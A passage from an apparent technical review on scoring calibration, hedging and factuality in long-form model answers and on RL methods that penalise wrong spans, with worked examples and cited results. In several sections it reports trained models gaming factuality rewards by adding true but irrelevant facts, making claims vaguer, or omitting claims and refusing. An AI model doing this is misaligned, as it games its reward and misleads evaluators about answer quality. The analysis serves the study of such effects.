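The Brier score separates A from B. As with the reward, a perfectly calibrated bin averages *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its share of true claims. A has a single bin with *p* = 0.8, which gives 0.16. B has moved most of its claims to 95%, where *p*(1 − *p*) is only 0.0475. But the Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination. Model C distinguishes its true claims from its false ones as well as B does, yet it scores worse than A because its stated confidences are far too low.

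C is also awkward to score with the hedge measures because it hedges every claim, which gives it the same precision and recall as A. Its hedges are still informative because they vary in strength, as in a biography that attaches "probably" to the safe claims and "possibly" to the doubtful ones. AUROC captures this difference. A count of hedged claims captures it only if the evaluator lowers the cut-off from 90% to 50%, which gives C the same 80% precision and 80% recall as B.

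Hedge precision also needs a comparison. A's 20% is simply its error rate, and a model that hedged 30 of its 100 claims at random would also end up at about 20%. Hedges carry information only if their precision is above the overall error rate. Likewise, recall means little without the share of true claims that the model hedges, which is 100% for A and 5% for B. If the evaluator records only the presence or absence of a hedge, these two shares determine the AUROC:

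AUROC = (1 + share of false claims hedged − share of true claims hedged) / 2.

For B, this is (1 + 0.80 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.875 again. A model that hedges true and false claims equally often gets 0.5, whether it hedges all of them, none, or a random third.

### When calibration error and discrimination disagree

ECE can get worse when a model becomes more useful. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example with two cases, one always false and one always true. A predictor that assigns both a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead assigns 0.49 to the false case and 0.51 to the true one, it ranks them perfectly, but its ECE rises to 0.49.

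This result also depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, 0.49 and 0.51 fall into different bins, and the ECE is 0.49. With five, both fall between 0.4 and 0.6, where the average confidence and the share of true cases are both 0.5, and the ECE is zero again. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that ECE depends on the number of bins and that uniformly high confidence can make it deceptively low when most answers are right.

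That seems to have happened in a study of long answers. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on biographies and other long-form questions, split the answers into claims, and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google Search. They compared several ways of measuring a model's confidence in a claim. In one, the model rated each claim from 0 to 10. In another, it wrote 20 more answers to the same question, and the confidence was the share of those answers that supported the claim. The results below are for Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024, on two of the question sets.

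| Question set | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | rating | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.63 |
| LongFact | 20 more answers | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.82 |
| Biographies | rating | 0.415 | 0.397 | 0.64 |
| Biographies | 20 more answers | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.84 |

On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, the ratings had the better ECE but were much worse at separating true claims from false ones. On the biographies, their ECE was about twelve times as high as on LongFact, while their AUROC hardly changed. The model probably gave most claims a high rating on both sets. Such ratings would be well calibrated on LongFact if most of its claims were true, but not on the biographies, where only about half of the claims had support. An evaluator who had seen only the LongFact ECE would have called the ratings well calibrated.

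A model can also be well calibrated on whole answers but poorly calibrated on individual claims. Suppose an answer contains one false claim at 90% confidence and one true claim at 10%. The average confidence is 50%, which matches the share of true claims, but both confidences are badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this in Mistral-7B. When they asked it whether each claim in a biography was true and showed it the context, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 for whole answers and 0.25 for claims. In most of their comparisons, the error was higher for claims than for answers.

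The confidences in this study came from separate queries, so they measure what someone can learn about a claim by asking the model. A reader of the biography sees only its wording, which may contain no hedges.

### Hedges in five released models

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined the wording of models' answers. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. They asked each question both in full and with its main subject removed. For example, a question about the tribe that Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention confidence, so any hedging was unprompted.

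Two of the researchers divided the answers between them, marked each one right or wrong, and rated its wording. "I think" and "might" counted as hedged. "Likely", "generally" and plain statements counted as qualified, and "definitely" counted as assertive. In the table below, the overall error rate and the precision for each form of question are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Complete question | Main subject missing | Both |
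|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted answers that were wrong | 39% | 52% | 44% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge (recall) | 22.3% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% | 11.1% |
| Hedged answers that were wrong (precision) | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The models hedged wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones, so their hedging was not indiscriminate. But the AUROC was only 0.56, and someone who checked only the hedged answers, 17% of the total, would have missed three quarters of the errors.

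A precision of 64% is more informative for complete questions than for questions without their subject. On complete questions, the estimated chance of an error rose from 39% to 64% for a reader who saw a hedge. On questions without their subject, more than half of the answers were wrong anyway. The models hedged more on these questions, but the increase was larger for right guesses than for wrong ones.

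When a question lacked a subject, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases, and Sadi and colleagues left these replies out of the hedge figures. When the models did answer, they rarely explained how they had understood the question. Only 27 of 471 answers named an assumed subject or pointed out that something was missing.

Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, and Nemotron 3 Super hedged about 18%. These figures alone do not show that Gemma 4 hedged more selectively, because it may also have hedged more of its right answers.

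The figures depend on the rating scale, which did not count "likely" as a hedge. A rater with a broader definition would find more hedges, perhaps on true and false answers alike. The two raters agreed only moderately on hedging at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). They then reread the definitions, rated hedging again and agreed on everything. On correctness, they agreed well from the start, but both had mistakenly marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later audit changed 247 labels.

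The study provides a baseline for released models, but it is limited as evidence about factuality training in two ways. The answers were short and had one verdict each, whereas in a biography the model can hedge one claim and assert the next. The researchers also compared finished models that differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of a span-level penalty, they would have needed to compare the same model trained with and without it.

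### What a phrase is worth

Sadi and colleagues' hedge categories are enough to compute precision, recall and AUROC, but ECE and the Brier score require a number for every phrase. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which studies models that combine retrieved documents with their own knowledge, reports accuracy at three levels of hedging but no ECE, because the hedge words have no numeric value.

Yeh and colleagues built a lexicon to supply such values. They collected hedging expressions from large language models and had another model write 20 sentences with each expression, based on statements that no one can check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models then each rated how confident every sentence sounded, from 0 to 100, three times, which produced up to 180 ratings per expression. The models were instructed to judge only the wording, not the content.

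The lexicon stores these ratings as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the typical reading of the phrase. The sum α + β measures how closely the readings agree. A phrase with α = 12 and β = 8 has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A phrase with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 has the same mean, so a lexicon with one number per phrase would treat the two as equal. But its standard deviation is 28 points, so one reader may take the phrase as a strong endorsement and another as a guess.

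Yeh and colleagues compared their model ratings with human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.85. The models' prompt included human ratings from the same study used for the comparison, so some of that agreement may come from the prompt. People also often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two sentences sounded more certain, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance.

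The probabilities a lexicon assigns to hedging phrases affect some scores more than others. Suppose a model attaches "probably" to all 100 of its claims, and 80 are true. If the lexicon sets "probably" at 80%, the ECE is zero, and at 65% it is 0.15. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because it depends only on how the phrases are ranked. An evaluator could also set "probably" to the percentage of "probably" claims that are true, but the ECE on those claims would then be zero by construction.

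The lexicon also needs a value for plain statements, and this may be its most important entry, because a model may leave most of its claims unhedged. Yeh and colleagues told their raters to score such sentences towards 100. Model D asserts everything and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0.20 if plain statements are valued at 100% and 0.10 if they are valued at 90%.

The researchers used the lexicon to rewrite answers as well as to measure them. Their method estimates a confidence for an answer and corrects it with a formula fitted to earlier right and wrong answers. A model then rewrites the answer using phrases from the lexicon whose values are close to the corrected confidence. Across three question sets and five models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions similar to those used to fit the formula.

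That improvement does not by itself show that the hedges became more selective. The formula, known as Platt scaling, shifts and stretches the confidences but normally keeps them in the same order. If a model asserts everything and is right 60% of the time, the correction lowers every confidence to about 60%, and the rewriting adds a similar hedge to every answer. The ECE falls and the AUROC stays at 0.5. The rewriting can improve selectivity when the initial confidence contains information that the wording lacked, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked 20 times. That signal worked best in their experiments.

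### Errors in the verdicts

All five scores assume the verifier's verdicts are correct. Zhang and colleagues checked their own pipeline by hand on 30 samples and found a 6.4% error rate, counting both badly split claims and wrong verdicts. They considered this manageable.

Errors of that size would, however, visibly change Model B's measured scores. If the verifier reversed 6.4% of the verdicts at random, it would mark about 71 of the 80 confident claims as true instead of 76. B's measured ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.05, its AUROC would fall from 0.875 to 0.79, and its hedge recall from 80% to 64%. Recall would fall this much because only 20 claims are false, so mislabeling even a few true claims as false makes that group much larger.

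Random grading errors make selective hedging look less selective, but errors that depend on the hedge can make it look more selective than it is. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark for models that grade answers and found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers that expressed confidence or doubt, especially doubt. Newer judges may be less biased, but the effect of this bias on the scores is easy to calculate.

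Suppose a model hedges 40 of its 100 claims at random, so that 32 of the hedged claims are true and 8 are false. Its hedge precision is 20%, the same as its error rate. If the judge then marks a quarter of the hedged true claims as false because of the hedge, the measured precision doubles to 40%. The error rate among the unhedged claims stays at 20%, so random hedging looks informative. Separating the hedge from the claim before verification prevents this.

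Splitting a response into claims also creates errors in the counts. MedScore's annotators also looked for redundant claims, where the splitter had repeated one statement at different levels of detail. For example, "I think she died in 1952" could become "Marwick died" and "Marwick died in 1952". If both inherit the hedge, the first counts as a hedged true claim, although the original hedge applied only to the date. If the date is wrong, only one of the two hedged claims is false, so a sensible hedge gets a precision of 50%.

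### Fewer claims and vaguer claims

Even with perfect verdicts, the scores cover only the claims that are in the answer. If further training teaches Model B to leave out the 20 claims it used to hedge, it will write 80 claims at 95% confidence, 76 of them true. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and its ECE stays at zero, but its AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.5, and it has no hedges left to score. The model has used its ability to recognise its errors to decide what to omit, though AUROC alone would suggest that it had lost that ability. The claim counts show what changed, because the answers now contain 16 fewer false claims and 4 fewer true ones.

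Extra claims can distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose Model A, which gives all 100 of its original claims 80%, adds 80 trivial truths such as "Marwick was a human being" at 99%. Its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because every trivial claim ranks above every false one, but it still hedges indiscriminately on the original 100. An evaluator can guard against this by comparing claims of similar difficulty or by removing trivial ones before scoring.

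A model can also make its claims vaguer without making fewer of them. Since Marwick taught at Durham and died in 1957, "She taught at an English university" and "She died in the 1950s" are both true, and neither needs a hedge.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, propose making claims less specific as an alternative to hedging, since readers may not know what to do with a claim marked "possibly". Their method samples many answers to a question and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most frequent answer, adds similar ones to form wider sets, and has a model write a claim that covers each set. If the samples for the date of Brexit include 2020 and 2019, a wider claim might cover both years. A statistical test on separate questions then determines how wide the sets must be to keep errors below a chosen limit. With this method, a seven-billion-parameter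 model scored higher on factuality than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions by answering less specifically. The grader did not penalise vagueness, so the score does not mean that the smaller model knew more.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the idea to long answers. The model splits its answer into claims, rates its confidence in each, and writes a series of vaguer versions of the doubtful ones. It keeps the most specific version that reaches a confidence threshold, or drops the claim if none does. Across five models and two sets of questions, this method gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting doubtful claims.

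To measure that trade-off, Goren and colleagues estimate how much information each claim contains from how far it narrows down the possibilities. They then divide the total for the revised answer by the total for the original. If a reader knows only that Marwick died in the twentieth century, an exact year narrows 100 possible years to one, and a decade narrows them to ten. On a logarithmic scale, the decade contains half as much information as the year, and omitting the claim provides no information.

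The table shows why a comparison before and after training needs this kind of measure as well as the number of claims.

| Version of the biography | Claims | True claims | False claims hedged | Employer and year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 0 of 2 | exact but wrong |
| Selective hedges | 5 | 3 | 2 of 2 | exact but wrong, with a warning |
| Omission | 3 | 3 | none left | missing |
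| Vaguer claims | 5 | 5 | none left | right but imprecise |
| Corrected claims | 5 | 5 | none left | exact and right |

The last three versions are all 100% accurate and have no hedges. Counting claims distinguishes omission from the other two, but only measuring specificity shows whether the model has learned where Marwick taught or has merely stopped naming the university.

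## Experiments that penalise wrong spans

Researchers who penalise wrong spans usually measure how much a model says after training and how much of that its sources support. These figures help to show whether the model corrects its errors, drops them, or drops correct statements along with them, but they show little about how it expresses uncertainty.

### Three rewards in competition

In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a model far smaller than current ones, to answer ambiguous factual questions in a few sentences. The prompt included passages with the relevant facts. They trained three reward models on errors that annotators had marked. The first checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, the second checks each sentence for incorrect or unverifiable facts, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. With the standard weights, the first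 model adds or subtracts 0.3 for each part of a sentence, and the second adds or subtracts 0.5 for each sentence.

They then varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed. The percentages below are the reward models' predictions on test questions.

| Weight on relevance | Parts without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
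|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 0.24 | 110 |

Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the share of sentences with a factual error from 14% to 24%, although the weight on factuality stayed the same. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the relevance reward pushes the model to answer the question directly instead of giving background information, which it can take from the passages. More than 80% of the factual errors that people had marked were in direct answers.

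They also removed each reward in turn. Without the factuality reward, the share of sentences free of factual errors fell from 83% to 64%, and the answers became 23% shorter. Without the completeness reward, they became 8% shorter and less complete. Without the relevance reward, the model copied so much from the passages that its answers were 76% longer.

The penalty for false sentences therefore made these answers longer, probably because every sentence without a factual error earned a reward and the model could easily copy such sentences from the passages. The factuality reward model also made many of its mistakes on sentences that heavily rephrased a passage, which probably encouraged copying further. A model that writes from memory and receives only penalties has neither incentive. The paper's main text reports no hedge counts or calibration results, so it is unclear whether the wording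 of the answers became more cautious.

### From verdicts to words

Later methods use a language model as the verifier and differ in how they assign its verdicts to individual words. In RLFH, developed by Wen and colleagues, the model assesses its own answers and receives a reward at the end of each claim that reflects both the claim's truth and its informativeness. Li and colleagues, who developed BALTO, point out that a fixed reward for every supported token can encourage padding, because the total reward grows with the number of facts. They tested a fixed reward within BALTO but did not run RLFH itself.

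Li and Ng's method, FSPO, first scores the whole answer. An answer gets 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. FSPO then adds the average of the sentence verdicts, which are +1 if the evidence supports the sentence, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The algorithm turns this score into an advantage for the answer and then corrects the sign for each sentence. If the answer's advantage is +0.8 or −0.8, the words in each kind of sentence get the following advantages.

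| Evidence on the sentence | Answer's advantage +0.8 | Answer's advantage −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Neutral | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Contradicts it | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The verdict on a sentence sets the sign of its advantage, but the size still comes from the score of the whole answer. If all the answers to a question have the same score, every advantage is zero, and even a contradicted sentence gets no penalty. A hedge such as "I'm not sure where she taught" probably falls in the neutral row, so the model would learn to write it more often if the rest of the answer was good and less often if the rest was bad, whether or not the doubt was justified. This effect on hedging is inferred from the formula.

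Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on HaluEval-QA, where the model has to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, rose from 48% to 83%. On TruthfulQA, its share of truthful answers rose from 38% to 58%. Its responses had higher factuality scores than those of a model trained with ordinary group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and were about as long. These tests did not involve biographies or other long factual answers, and the paper's main text has no hedge counts or calibration results.

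### How BALTO assigns credit

BALTO removes the link between the size of a penalty and the score of the whole answer. For each answer, a verifier model lists the factual claims, compares each one with the supplied documents, and quotes the smallest segment responsible for any error. A program then finds these segments in the answer and labels every token:

- **−1** for a token in a wrong segment. If the verifier can't isolate the error, this covers the whole claim.
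- **+1** for a token in a supported claim, unless the token also belongs to a wrong segment.
- **0** for everything else, including the correct words of a false claim.

For tokens labelled −1 or 0, the label is also the advantage. If an answer has *N*⁻ wrong tokens and *N*⁺ supported ones, each supported token gets an advantage of *N*⁻/*N*⁺, so the advantages in the answer sum to zero.

BALTO learns only from answers that contain an error, and it never compares one answer with another. If an answer has no errors, every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues chose this so that the model gains nothing by adding safe claims to an already correct answer. If an answer has no supported tokens, only the penalties apply.

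Li and colleagues also argue that narrow penalties make training less noisy. They prove that BALTO's updates vary less than updates from a whole-response reward if four times the average of (*N*⁻)² is less than the answer's length, *T*. The proof treats the labels as fixed and makes simplifying assumptions about how the tokens' updates are correlated. If 2.77% of tokens are wrong, the average in their financial answers, the condition becomes 4 × (0.0277*T*)² < *T*, which is true for answers of up to about 326 tokens. BALTO may also be less noisy on longer answers, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

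During training, BALTO's updates averaged 0.020 in size, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for whole-response methods. Update size does not directly measure noise, because an update that gives most tokens zero or near-zero weight would be small anyway.

### Changing the balance

The most useful results on whether models retreat come from Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with reference documents. Li and colleagues report two percentages. *Faithfulness* is the share of answers with no unsupported claims. *Informativeness* is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.

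| Training | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | reference |
| BALTO, balanced | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| No positive reward | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Half the balanced reward | 87.5 | 43.4 |
| Twice the balanced reward | 90.2 | 54.1 |
| Fixed reward of 0.3 per supported token | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| Fixed reward of 1 per supported token | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 |

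The version with no positive reward tests the earlier argument that pure penalties favour omission. Its informativeness was 22 points lower than the balanced version's, which fits that argument. But its faithfulness was also 14 points lower, and a model that had only learned to leave out doubtful claims should have become more faithful. One possible explanation is that penalising a wrong figure makes that figure less likely without making the right one more likely, so the model may switch to another wrong one. The positive reward reinforces figures that the model copied correctly from the document.

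With a fixed reward of 1, an answer with 60 supported tokens and 3 wrong ones gets +60 and −3. The penalty is a small part of the signal, so training mostly encourages the model to make more supported statements. This version had the highest informativeness, but half of its answers still contained an error. A fixed reward of 0.3 should have been a compromise, but it scored lower than a reward of 1 on both measures. The same happened on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on documents, and the reason is unclear.

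Penalising the whole false claim also lowered both scores. If every word of "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" gets −1, the model learns to avoid a sentence about revenue that needed only a different number. This complicates teaching a model to hedge, because a penalty on the whole claim can apply to a hedge inside it, while the narrower penalty that worked better gives the hedge a score of zero.

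A hedge in a supported claim may get the same small positive advantage as the words around it. A plain statement of the same claim also gets that advantage, so on average BALTO does not directly train the model to hedge more or less. Li and colleagues outline a version that would pass rewards back to earlier words, as Wu and colleagues' algorithm does, but they have not tested it.

### Wrong labels

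The researchers also deliberately introduced errors into the labels. When they removed the penalty from a random 20% of the wrong tokens, faithfulness fell from 92.5 to 87.5 and informativeness from 57.9 to 55.7. When they marked a random 20% of the supported tokens as wrong, faithfulness fell to 76.5 and informativeness to 43.4.

The difference makes sense because wrong tokens are rare. In an answer with 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, missing 20% of the errors leaves 2.4 of the 3 penalties in place on average. Mislabelling 20% of the supported tokens adds 12 false penalties, so four out of five penalties fall on correct words. Because correct statements are then penalised too, training pushes the model more strongly towards saying less.

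Li and colleagues had people check 90 samples to measure how accurate the real labels were. The verifier found 92.4% of the unsupported claims, but nearly one in five of the claims it flagged was flagged wrongly (81.3% were unsupported). When it correctly identified a false claim, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were part of the error. Its mistakes are thus much less harmful than those in the 20% test. However, if wrong flags are more common for unusual or heavily rephrased statements, training would discourage those statements even when they are true.

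### What the informativeness score can show

On 42% of the questions, the balanced version made fewer claims than the untrained model. The score does not measure how much content was lost, because an answer with 19 claims instead of 20 counts as a failure, just like an answer with one claim.

The informativeness score also counts false claims. Deleting only the false claims from the untrained model's answers would give a faithfulness score of 100 but an informativeness score of 34.6, because only the 34.6% of answers that had no errors would keep all their claims. The version of BALTO with no positive reward has a higher informativeness score than that.

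Random variation also affects these scores, because even the untrained model would sometimes make fewer claims if it answered the same question again. When two answers come from the same distribution, the chance that the second has at least as many claims as the first is 50% plus half the chance of a tie. If Li and colleagues sampled their answers at random, a score of 57.9 could therefore be compatible with no loss. Scores clearly below 50, such as 36.1 for the version with no positive reward, are better evidence that the trained model makes fewer claims, though the missing claims could be the false ones.

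A test on MT-RAG, a set of conversations with reference answers, gives some evidence that BALTO training does not strip out useful content. After the training, answers contained 47.4% of the words in the reference answers, up from 44.7%. Training with a whole-response reward left this figure almost unchanged at 44.4%. Matching words is a crude measure of content, but leaving out errors does not lower the score.

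These experiments test only whether documents in the prompt support a claim. When BALTO penalises a wrong figure, the right one is usually in those documents, and the model can learn to copy it more carefully. A model that writes about Edda Marwick from memory may have no right answer to give, so hedging or omission is more often its only way to avoid the penalty. BALTO may therefore cause more hedging and omission on recalled facts than on facts from financial documents. Li and colleagues suggest that a verifier could search for evidence on recalled facts, but they have not trained a model this way.

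An answer can also be supported by its source document and still be false. ConFiQA, another of the test sets, contains deliberately false documents, and a model scores well by following them. The trained Qwen3-8B was faithful in 97.5% of its answers there, compared with 92.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model without this training. On the financial questions, where the documents are real, Opus 4.8 was ahead with 96.8%.

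### Finer and coarser signals in the same experiment

Li and colleagues also trained the same models with whole-response rewards, using the same verifier. One version of GRPO gives an answer a reward of 1 if all its claims are supported and 0 otherwise, while another uses the share of claims that are supported as the reward. They also adapted FSPO so that it flips the sign of individual claims. The table shows faithfulness, then informativeness, for Qwen3-8B.

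| Method | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all or nothing | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of supported claims | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO with no positive reward | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| BALTO, balanced | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

On FinLLM-Eval, balanced BALTO and the second version of GRPO were almost equally faithful, but BALTO was about seven points more informative. BALTO was more faithful than this version of GRPO in all eight combinations of model and dataset, including those with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and more informative in five. It was more informative than training with the all-or-nothing reward in seven combinations and 0.1 points behind in the eighth.

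These results suggest that finer signals can reduce retreat, but narrow penalties alone did not. Without a positive reward, BALTO did worse on both measures than GRPO rewarded by the share of supported claims, on these two datasets and on ConFiQA. GRPO includes a positive signal, because it gives a positive advantage to answers with more support than their group's average. Encouraging supported statements seems to matter at least as much as penalising errors precisely.

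FSPO was more informative but less faithful than BALTO in all eight combinations. Li and colleagues multiply the two measures, and BALTO's product was higher than every other trained model's. But on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, the untrained Qwen3-4B has a higher product than any of its trained versions because its informativeness is 100 by definition. Multiplication also penalises a drop in the number of claims equally whether the lost claims were true or false.

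The verifier that provided the training labels also measured faithfulness, which could favour models that learned its quirks. As an independent check, another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, compared pairs of answers. It preferred BALTO's answers in most comparisons, but with Qwen3-4B on the financial questions, the answers from GRPO with the share of supported claims as its reward won 57.7% of the time.

### Which claims disappear under whole-response rewards

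Some studies of whole-response rewards count true and false claims separately, which makes it easier to see what the model drops. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a strict whole-response reward. Its verifier compares an answer with documents from the web and gives it 0 if it finds any clear contradiction, whether the answer has one error or twenty, and 1 otherwise.

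Before training, Qwen3-8B made 30.0 claims per biography, of which 8.8 were correct. After training, it made 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct, so it made about 16 fewer false claims per biography and almost as many correct ones.

The reward alone does not explain why the correct claims survived, because an answer with no errors earns 1 however little it contains, and under the verifier's instructions, omitting information is not an error. The training offsets this with a penalty of strength *β* for drifting from the original model. In theory, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. All error-free answers get the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the original model.

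This still favours short answers, but how strongly depends on how accurate the model's claims are. Suppose the original model writes one-claim and five-claim biographies equally often, and each claim has a 0.9 chance of being true. Then 90% of the short biographies and 59% of the long ones are free of errors. If the trained model writes only error-free biographies in their original proportions, 60% of them will be short. If each claim has only a 0.3 chance of being true, more than 99% will be short. The model therefore shortens its answers most where its claims are least accurate, even though the reward doesn't single out any particular claim.

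The value of *β* mattered a great deal. In one set of tests, setting *β* to 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and setting it to 0.003 prevented this.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also gave credit only if every claim in a long answer had support, but they removed the penalty for drifting. To discourage sparse answers, they subtracted up to 0.2 for low information density. This is a weak incentive, because a minimal answer that is certain to be right still earns 0.8. A detailed answer is the better choice only if it has at least an 80% chance of containing no errors. If it makes 20 independent claims, each would need about a 98.9% chance of being right.

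The table compares the average number of claims per answer before and after training. The figures for Wang and colleagues are calculated from their claim counts and accuracy. In one version they verified only the final answer, and in the other the model also summarised its reasoning for the verifier. The last row comes from training with a different reward, the share of claims that are supported.

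| Training and questions | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, FActScore, answer only | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, FActScore, with summary | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, LongFact, answer only | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, LongFact, with summary | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
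| Share of supported claims, six question sets | 23.5 → 30.0 | 22.1 → 10.1 |

The rows for Wang and colleagues are for Qwen3-4B. On LongFact, where 90% of the model's claims were true before training, the version trained on answers alone dropped about five true claims for every false one. Dropping claims at random would have given a ratio of about nine to one, so the model was only slightly selective. On FActScore, the same training removed far more false claims than true ones, but most of the original claims were false. Refusals probably account for some of the removed claims. Human readers found that the trained model declined about 30% of the FActScore questions, and the researchers count an answer with no claims as correct.

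The contrast with the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues may be due to the missing penalty for drifting, but the models, questions and verifiers also differ. Wang and colleagues also observed that models become cautious early in training. When they trained another model, MiMo-7B, its rate of wrong answers on short trivia questions dropped sharply in the first 40 steps, while its rate of correct answers rose mainly after that.

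This comparison leaves out BALTO because Li and colleagues report neither the number of true claims nor the number of false ones. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether BALTO's more precise penalty also makes the model more selective about what it omits.

### Safe facts about something else

The last row of the table comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that has up to three parts:

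*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. The first part measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance. The extra 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 for precision if that claim is supported, while an answer with ten supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 0.91.

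| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

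The model trained with the reward for precision and detail made 63% more supported claims and half as many unsupported ones. But a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred its answers to the original model's only 37% of the time. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

For example, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model in their early experiments replied that he is an immigration attorney and that specific details about his work were not readily available. It then wrote a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

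A model can also avoid errors by replacing relevant claims with true but irrelevant ones, which neither precision nor the number of claims can detect. In Marwick's biography, it would mean replacing her employer and year of death with facts about mosses. A span-level penalty does not prevent this, because facts about mosses contain no wrong words. BALTO's balanced reward might even encourage it, since any supported statement in an answer with an error gets a positive advantage, whether or not it is relevant. The rule that error-free answers get no reward limits this incentive but does not remove it.

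Chen, Asai and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were supported. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to general requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With their all-or-nothing reward, the score was 53.9. They argue that this favours coarse rewards, because adding safe statements to an answer that contains an error raises its share of supported claims but does not change its all-or-nothing score.

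### Abstention on short questions

Chen, Asai and colleagues also claim that their model learned "calibrated abstention" on short questions. They told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain and tested it on PopQA (questions about well-known and obscure subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The figures below are percentages of all questions, some of them calculated from the error rates and accuracies in the paper.

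| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 18 | 49 | 44 |
| Wrong | 71 | 27 | 50 | 28 |
| "I don't know" | 8 | 55 | 1 | 28 |

On PopQA, the model's wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and its correct answers by about 2. If these net changes reflect what happened to individual questions, about 95% of the answers it withdrew would have been wrong. Withdrawing answers at random would have given 78%, the original error rate among attempted answers. On GPQA, 82% of the withdrawn answers would have been wrong, compared with 51% for random withdrawal. Treating each "I don't know" as a hedge gives an AUROC of about 0.75 on PopQA and 0.67 on GPQA.

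The model could still give the answers it withheld when the researchers required it to guess. Its accuracy on PopQA was then 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

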